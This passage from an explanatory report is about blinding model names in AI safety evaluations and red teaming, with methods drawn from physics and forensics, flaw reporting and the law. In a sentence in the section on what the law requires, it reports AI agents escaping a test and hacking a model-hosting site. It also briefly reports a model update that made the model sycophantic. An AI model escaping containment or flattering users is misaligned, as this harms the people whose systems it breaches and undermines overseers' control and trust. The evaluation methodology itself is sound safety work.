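FLARE-AI, the reporting system they built, replaces these forms with a single form. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to submit as evidence. The form has up to 30 fields, but only six are required. The system turns the answers into a standard file that other organisations' software can read. If the reporter names a model, the system adds the relevant developers, security teams and databases to the list of suggested recipients. The reporter chooses who receives the file, or can download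 it without sending it to anyone.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also acknowledge that collecting unrepaired flaws in one place could attract attackers. In a blinded evaluation, the organiser would have to file the report, because FLARE-AI has nowhere to send a report about "Model B".

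Naming only the tested model in the public notice can mislead readers when other models have the same flaw. If the institute tries the spreadsheet attack only on Otter and publishes a warning about that model, a hospital might switch to Kestrel, which could be just as vulnerable. Before publishing, the institute should try the attack on other leading models, warn every affected developer and agree with them on one publication date. Otherwise, criminals will learn from the first notice what to try on the models that nobody has repaired. The notice should list the models the attack worked on, those it failed on and those the institute didn't test.

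### When the name isn't enough

Suppose Denby says it has fixed the flaw, and the attack no longer works when the institute tries it on "Otter 2". The institute still has to confirm that it tested the repaired system and that the hospital uses the same one.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, argue that this problem undermines many published safety claims. By referential security, they mean that people can later determine which system a claim was about. They describe the link between a name and a system as

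r(i; c) = s

Here i is the identifier, such as "Otter 2", and c is the context, which includes the time, the user's region and the route to the model. The result, s, is the exact configuration of the system that answers. The identifier is stable over a set of contexts if it leads to the same configuration in all of them. If it isn't stable, a safety claim may have been true of the system that evaluators tested, but later readers can't tell whether it applies to the one they are using.

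A model can change while its name stays the same, as GPT-4o did in April 2025, when an update made it unusually eager to agree with users. OpenAI reversed the update within four days. A retest during those days could have given a different result from one a week earlier.

Dated version names are supposed to prevent this. To test them, Ristea and Mavroudis used the "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI attached to replies to identify the configuration behind them. Between March and May 2026 they sent the same prompt to six model names, using the same settings and account, and collected 69,600 fingerprints. Even the most stable name, a dated version of GPT-4o from May 2024, returned 37 different fingerprints, and the most common appeared only 18.8% of the time. The undated name "gpt-4.1" returned 223.

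These results show that the fingerprint isn't a stable identifier, but not that the models' safety changed. A new fingerprint might reflect a hardware change that makes no practical difference to the replies. OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the fingerprint means and has since deprecated it.

A separate test in June 2026 did find different safety results for the same model name. The experimenter sent the same 100 harmful requests to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro preview through Google's programming interface and through OpenRouter, at the same time and with the same instructions. A panel of 11 AI judges found that the model complied with 57% of the requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google.

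The first two routes might have led to different versions, so the experimenter next compared two routes within OpenRouter that both reported the same dated version. One complied with about 27% of the requests and the other with a few percent. The first answered 25 requests that the second refused, and refused none that the second answered.

The results also changed over time on the original OpenRouter route, where the same dated version complied with 57% of the requests at the start and 19% twelve days later. An institute that had reported a flaw on the first day could have mistaken that drop for a repair.

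The experiment tested one model on 100 requests, mostly with one attempt at each, and 36 of the 100 outcomes changed when the experimenter repeated the first run. But the gap between routes persisted when the experimenter tried 20 of the requests five times each, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Hidden instructions, different settings or different weights could have caused the gap, and outsiders can't check OpenRouter's labels for its routes. The instructions also told the model to be as helpful as possible, so the rates don't describe ordinary use.

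Ristea and Mavroudis suggest two ways to identify the system more reliably. In the first, the provider runs the model inside a secure enclave, like the one in Google's "double-blind" pilot. The enclave signs each reply with a code tied to the exact weights and configuration, so changing either produces a different code. But this needs the provider's cooperation, and the infrastructure to do it on a commercial scale doesn't exist yet.

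The other method needs no cooperation from the provider. Outsiders record how the system answers a set of prompts, then later check whether its answers still follow the same pattern. This can reveal an accidental change, but it can't prove that two systems are identical. A provider that recognises the prompts could also tune a new version to give the expected answers.

Until providers offer something better, the institute can record the date, route, region, account type and settings for every test, along with any version label the provider supplies. The access manager can keep these details with the real names while the testers see only "Model B". The details should go into the report to Denby, and the institute should repeat the retest through the route customers use.

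### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Before releasing or modifying such a model, they must also publish a transparency report that includes the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. These duties fall on particular companies, so the state can't use a test result to enforce them unless it knows whose model was tested.

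The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets members of the public report incidents too. A report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. The list doesn't separately require a version or a route.

Most flaws found in red teaming probably won't qualify as incidents. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, California said the event didn't meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). If a real break-in didn't meet it, a poison recipe that a tester obtained under controlled conditions is unlikely to qualify.

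When developers do report an incident, the public may never learn which company was involved. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, though officials may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing annual summaries by 1 January 2027, but Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes that these will be anonymised.

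New York and Illinois have also passed laws that cover incident reporting for the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents and possible remedies to the European Commission's AI Office. Providers can show that they are meeting such duties by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the version published in July 2025, they should identify the model involved in an incident. But a name may not be enough here either. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the Act assumes an audit stays informative until the provider declares a change, but providers often change their systems without announcing it.

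California may soon require more outside testing. It has passed two laws on AI auditors, but *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that neither requires developers to undergo an audit. One creates a voluntary scheme for state-approved auditors, and the other requires auditors to register from 2029. On 18 November 2026, the governor's office published recommendations for mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment, and for wider incident reporting (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These recommendations are not yet law. SB 53 sets deadlines for reporting incidents but not for fixing flaws that outside testers find.

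## At which stages should names be hidden, and when should they be restored?

An evaluator should hide model names while people or programs are judging the models, and restore them once the judgements are final so that developers can fix their models and buyers can choose between them. Red teaming is a harder case because knowing the name both biases and helps the testers, so a thorough test needs one team that knows the name and one that doesn't.

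### A staged procedure

For the safety institute's test of Kestrel and Otter, the procedure could run like this:

1. The access manager acts as key-holder, gives both chatbots code names, with a different set for each tester, and keeps the only list of which is which. The key-holder does no testing, judging or analysis.
2. The institute freezes its rules in writing. They cover what counts as a successful attack, how many hours each model gets, what to do about missing replies, which transcripts the analyst may exclude, and when the results will come out. The institute tries the rules on a third chatbot first.
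3. Testers attack both models blind.
4. Judges mark the transcripts under fresh code names and in random order, without seeing one another's verdicts. They can't change their marks afterwards.
5. Testers and judges guess which model they had, and the key-holder checks the guesses with a measure such as the blinding index.
6. The analyst runs the frozen analysis on "Model A" and "Model B", and a colleague reviews it. Then the key-holder restores the names.
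7. The institute privately tells Marlow and Denby their own results on the same day, and gives both the same time to point out factual errors and begin repairs.
8. The institute publishes the named results on the date it chose in step 2, but holds back the details of attacks that still work.

A date fixed in advance makes it harder for a company, or a nervous manager, to delay a bad result indefinitely.

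The rule for handling missing replies is easy to forget. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a blind comparison that left out any prompt a model failed to answer, and acknowledges that this could bias the selection. If Otter tends to crash on the most dangerous requests, leaving those out could change its score a lot. An analyst who chose the rule after seeing the results could pick the one that gave the result they preferred.

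Researchers have already used or proposed parts of this procedure. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its predictions, prompts, pass marks and scoring scripts before data collection, in a system that records every later change. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a "sealed exam" in which developers commit to a version before the tasks are revealed. The organisers would hide names during scoring where they could, then release the tasks and scoring code so that others could check the results.

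### Blind analysis in physics

The practice of freezing the analysis before restoring the names comes from physics. In 2015 the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for other sciences to adopt "blind analysis", in which scientists work on altered data so that they don't know their results until they have mostly finished the analysis (Stanford News, 2015).

Researchers may stop looking for mistakes once they get the answer they expected. In *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, Roodman points to a set of published measurements of particle lifetimes that agreed suspiciously well. Agreement that close would occur by chance only 1.5% of the time.

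One remedy is to hide the answer inside the software. The KTeV experiment, which measured a very small difference in how certain particles decay, had its program display

hidden value = (1 or −1) × true value + C

The program chose the sign and the constant C at random and kept both secret. The physicists could see that a correction had changed the result, but not whether it had moved the result towards the value they expected. They removed the disguise a week before announcing the result.

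The closest precedent for a blind comparison of two chatbots is an experiment by STAR, a physics collaboration in the United States, which looked for a small difference between collisions of ruthenium nuclei and collisions of zirconium nuclei. *Methods for a blind analysis of isobar data* (Adam, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2019) describes three steps. Analysts first developed their code on files that mixed both kinds of collision. They then received files that each held one kind, without knowing which, and could make only limited corrections. Finally, they ran the frozen code on the fully labelled data.

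Only two experts knew how the disguise worked, and neither could take part in the blind analyses. STAR also discarded about a tenth of the collisions at random, so that nobody could identify a nucleus by counting collisions. An AI evaluator has to hide similar clues, since response times, error messages or the cost of each reply could identify a chatbot even without its name.

After unblinding, STAR's analysts could correct only arithmetic errors and accidental departures from the plan, and they had to publish the uncorrected result too. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) gives a looser rule, which is to change nothing "unless people would regard you as stupid not to do so".

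STAR soon needed an exception too. Its preset criteria assumed that the two kinds of collision would be nearly identical apart from the effect it was looking for, but they produced different numbers of particles. The difference was a few percent, while the effect was expected to be about 1%, according to *Implications of the isobar run results for chiral magnetic effect* (2022). STAR reported no sign of the effect that met its criteria. It then began a separate analysis to explain the difference, as *Chiral magnetic effect in heavy ion collisions and beyond* (2022) recounts.

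The same could happen to the institute. Its frozen script might count every reply without a refusal message as a successful attack, even when Otter refuses by sending an empty reply. The institute should then publish the rate under the original rule, the corrected rate, and the reason for the change. It should also label the correction as made after unblinding, as *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) does with its later analyses. Step 2 includes a practice run because it might catch such a problem beforehand. STAR also held a practice run, using collisions of gold nuclei.

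### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Physicists can often wait until the end to reveal everything, but forensic scientists need some context along the way, so they release it in steps.

After the 2004 train bombings in Madrid, FBI analysts declared with "100 percent certainty" that a fingerprint belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. They were wrong. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) suggests that they may have been biased by knowing that Mayfield was Muslim and had represented someone accused of terrorism. (CSAFE is a forensic statistics centre at Iowa State University.)

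Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed a procedure for DNA samples that contain material from several people. A case manager knows the whole case, but the analyst at first sees only the sample from the crime scene. The analyst records which genetic variants it contains, how many people contributed, and what the test may have missed. The analyst then sees the profile of anyone who should be in the sample, such as the victim, calculates how common the remaining profile is, and sees the suspect's profile last. Because each step is on record, the analyst can't quietly reinterpret an ambiguous sample to fit the suspect.

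A later version of the method also limits how far analysts may revise their first conclusions, and requires them to state how confident they are. CSAFE's expanded version helps a laboratory decide which information to release first. Analysts rate each piece of information from 1 to 5 on how strongly it could bias them, how objective it is and how relevant it is to the task.

A judge of chatbot transcripts can see from the start that a reply stopped at the length limit, because this is relevant and unlikely to bias anyone. The fact that Denby's last model failed badly should stay hidden, because it is biasing and doesn't help the judge decide whether this reply is harmful. A note that a filter replaced the original reply is relevant but could bias the judge. The judge could first mark what the user saw, and then read the note before recording whether the model or the filter had refused.

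After Krane and colleagues published their proposal, the biologist Jeffrey Wells replied that nobody knew how common this bias was in DNA work, so nobody would know whether the new procedure had helped. Brent Ostrum, another critic, pointed out that several of the studies Krane and colleagues cited had tested students, and that two studies of qualified fingerprint experts had tested only five and six people.

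Later evidence supports at least one part of the approach, hiding the first examiner's conclusion from the second. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* cites a study of real firearms cases in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner was blinded. More disagreement doesn't prove more accuracy, but a second opinion adds little if the second examiner mostly repeats the first. The institute's judges should therefore work separately even if they have never heard of Otter.

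Telling judges to ignore a name is a poor substitute for hiding it. Dror (2025) argues in *Biased and Biasing* that willpower doesn't remove bias and that trying to suppress bias can make it stronger.

### Two red teams

Based on a workshop it held in December 2024, CSET reported that AI red teaming had no agreed best practices. The two-team design below is an untested proposal.

The institute divides its testers at random into a blinded team and an informed team, and gives both the same number of hours on each model. The informed team can read the developer's documentation and look up earlier attacks, but this time counts towards its hours. The teams don't talk to each other until both have finished.

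The key-holder first has to remove any mention of "Otter" or "Denby" from the informed team's prompts. The same blinded judges then mark all the transcripts, mixed together.

The report should give the two teams' results separately because they have different uses. The blinded team's attack success rates are better for comparing Kestrel with Otter, since the testers approached both models with the same information. The informed team's results show what a prepared attacker can do to each model.

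Informed testers' findings are a poor basis for ranking models. If Denby publishes 200 pages about Otter and Marlow publishes ten about Kestrel, informed testers may find more flaws in Otter only because Denby was more open. A rate pooled across the informed and blinded teams would mix two questions, and it would change whenever the institute moved hours from one team to the other.

The number of distinct flaws also belongs in the report. Suppose the blinded team finds 8 flaws in Otter and the informed team finds 11, of which 5 are the same. Together they have found 14, and 6 of those came only from the informed team. The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many flaws there are altogether:

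estimated total = 8 × 11 ÷ 5 ≈ 18

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the two teams search independently. Neither assumption is quite true, since both teams will find the obvious flaws and some flaws may be almost impossible to find without the documentation. Still, an estimate of 18 is useful because it suggests there may be more flaws than the 14 found.

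An institute with too few testers for two teams can use the forensic laboratories' method. Its testers could work blind for three days, save their results, then learn the model's name and continue for two more days. The institute couldn't tell how much the name helped, though, because by the fourth day the testers would also have had three days of practice on the model.

### When the names alone create a difference

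In a larger test, the institute collects 500 transcripts from each chatbot. Judges mark every transcript blind. Once all the judges have finished, each transcript goes to a different judge, who sees the model's real name.

| | Kestrel 4 | Otter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, judged blind | 100 of 500 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Successful attacks, judged with names | 90 of 500 (18%) | 130 of 500 (26%) |
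| Change when judges saw the name | −2 points | +6 points |

If the institute had used only the second set of marks, it would have reported that Otter was 8 points worse. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so it would have looked convincing. But the transcripts were the same in both rounds, and the blind judges found no gap. A larger sample would have made the false difference look more certain.

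The separate changes of −2 and +6 are less reliable than the 8-point gap, because the judges may have become stricter or more lenient between the two rounds and so moved both models' rates in the same direction. If they became 2 points stricter, for example, the name "Kestrel" lowered its model's rate by 4 points and the name "Otter" raised its model's rate by 4, which is still a gap of 8 points.

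The institute should publish 20% for both models as its main result. The margin of error is about 3.5 points for each model and about 5 points for the difference between them, so the test found no difference but can't rule out a small one. The same report should include the rates from the round in which judges saw the names, under a heading such as "Effect of showing names to judges". Leaving them out would hide a fault in a common way of scoring such tests. Averaging the two rounds would be worse, because the resulting rates of 19% and 23% would keep half of the false gap.

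The judges who saw the models' names may sometimes have been right. A judge who knew that the model was Otter might also have known that it writes quantities in an unusual shorthand, and so recognised a working recipe that the blind judges had missed. The institute can check this by giving an expert panel every transcript whose verdict changed, for both models and in both directions, with the names hidden. If the panel finds that the shorthand matters, the institute should explain it to all the judges and have them mark all 1,000 transcripts again, blind. It should report the new result as a correction next to the original 20%.

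### What it costs

Blinding takes at least two people. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* explains that in psychology experiments, one person has to disguise the data and another has to analyse it. The Houston Forensic Science Center slips invented cases into its analysts' normal work to check their accuracy. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, estimate that a larger programme like this needs at least two full-time staff.

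The Houston staff also had to learn what gave the invented cases away. Analysts spotted some because the handwriting on the forms was too neat, and one because the gun came from the laboratory's own collection. In all, they identified 51 of the 901 invented cases completed by the end of 2018. To get analysts to report their suspicions, the laboratory gave them a gift card for each correct guess and fined them a dollar for each wrong one. The reward made them more alert to invented cases, so an AI evaluator who copied it might encourage testers to spend time identifying the model.

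Blinding also causes delay. Physicists usually need longer for a blind analysis, and an AI evaluator has to add a practice run, a review before unblinding and time for the developers to respond. If these steps take two months, Denby may have replaced Otter by the time the report appears. The institute can save time by blinding only the judges, which mostly means removing names from finished transcripts.

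The hardest drawback to reduce is the need to trust the key-holder, who could leak the names or swap the labels after seeing the scores. One protection is a cryptographic commitment to the list of code names. Before testing starts, the key-holder sends both developers a short code calculated from the list and a long random number. At the end, the key-holder reveals the list and the number so the developers can check the code. With two chatbots, there are only two possible lists, so without the random number Denby could calculate the code for each list and see which one matched.

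Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, propose that each AI judge commit to its score on a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, before the software reveals which model wrote the answer. Their evidence that names bias judges is weak. Only 3 of the 36 comparisons in their two main categories were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 2. Even so, the protocol would stop a judge from changing a score after learning the name, though it can't show that nobody told the judge the name beforehand.

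### Where blinding does not fit

Some evaluations require evidence that identifies the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes audits in which outsiders examine a model's internals, its training, and the company's governance records and security, and interview the staff. An auditor can't interview Denby's engineers without knowing that they work for Denby. The paper relies on other protections against bias, including disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. The institute could still blind part of such an audit by sending any chatbot transcripts to outside judges.

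Assessments of company conduct have the same difficulty. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators, such as whistleblower protection, military work and leaders' public statements. Overall grades ranged from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Even without names, experts would recognise most of these companies from the evidence, and removing the identifying details would remove much of what they have to grade.

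The Future of Life Institute's reviewers decide for themselves how much weight each indicator deserves, which leaves plenty of room for a company's reputation to affect the grade. The institute tries to limit bias by using the same search methods for every company, setting absolute standards and averaging the reviewers' grades. But it keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see whether one reviewer was unusually generous to one company. It could publish those grades without the reviewers' names, or try blind grading on a few fairly generic documents, such as whistleblowing policies.

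Exploratory work is also hard to blind completely. Roodman notes that physicists can't hide the important part of their data when they don't know where a new particle might appear. Similarly, red teamers looking for an unfamiliar kind of failure can't write the scoring rule in advance. But they can explore one set of conversations freely, write the rule, and then apply it blind to a new set.

An urgent danger should override the schedule. If a tester gets working instructions for a poison from a chatbot that millions of people use, the key-holder should contact the developer that day. The institute should set beforehand what counts as urgent and who decides, because otherwise people may be quicker to raise the alarm about a company they already distrust.

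### Which stages to blind

| Type of evaluation | Testers | Judges | Analysts | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scored by a program | Little to gain | No judges | Blind until exclusions are final | Named |
| Benchmark scored by people or AI judges | Little to gain | Blind | Blind until the analysis is final | Named |
| Public vote between two chatbots | Blind until they vote | The testers are the judges | Blind where possible | Named |
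| Red teaming to compare models | Blind | Blind | Blind until the analysis is final | Named, after private notice |
| Red teaming to find the worst flaws | One blinded team, one informed | Blind | Blind until the analysis is final | Named, with the teams' results separate |
| Retest after a repair | Informed | Blind, with old and new transcripts mixed | Blind until the analysis is final | Named, with the version |
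| Audit of weights or internal documents | Informed | Blind for transcripts only | Informed | Named, with secrets removed |
| Assessment of a company's conduct | Informed | Informed, except for generic documents | Informed | Named |
| Urgent danger | May stay blind | Quick check, blind if possible | Informed at once | Named as soon as a warning would reduce the harm |
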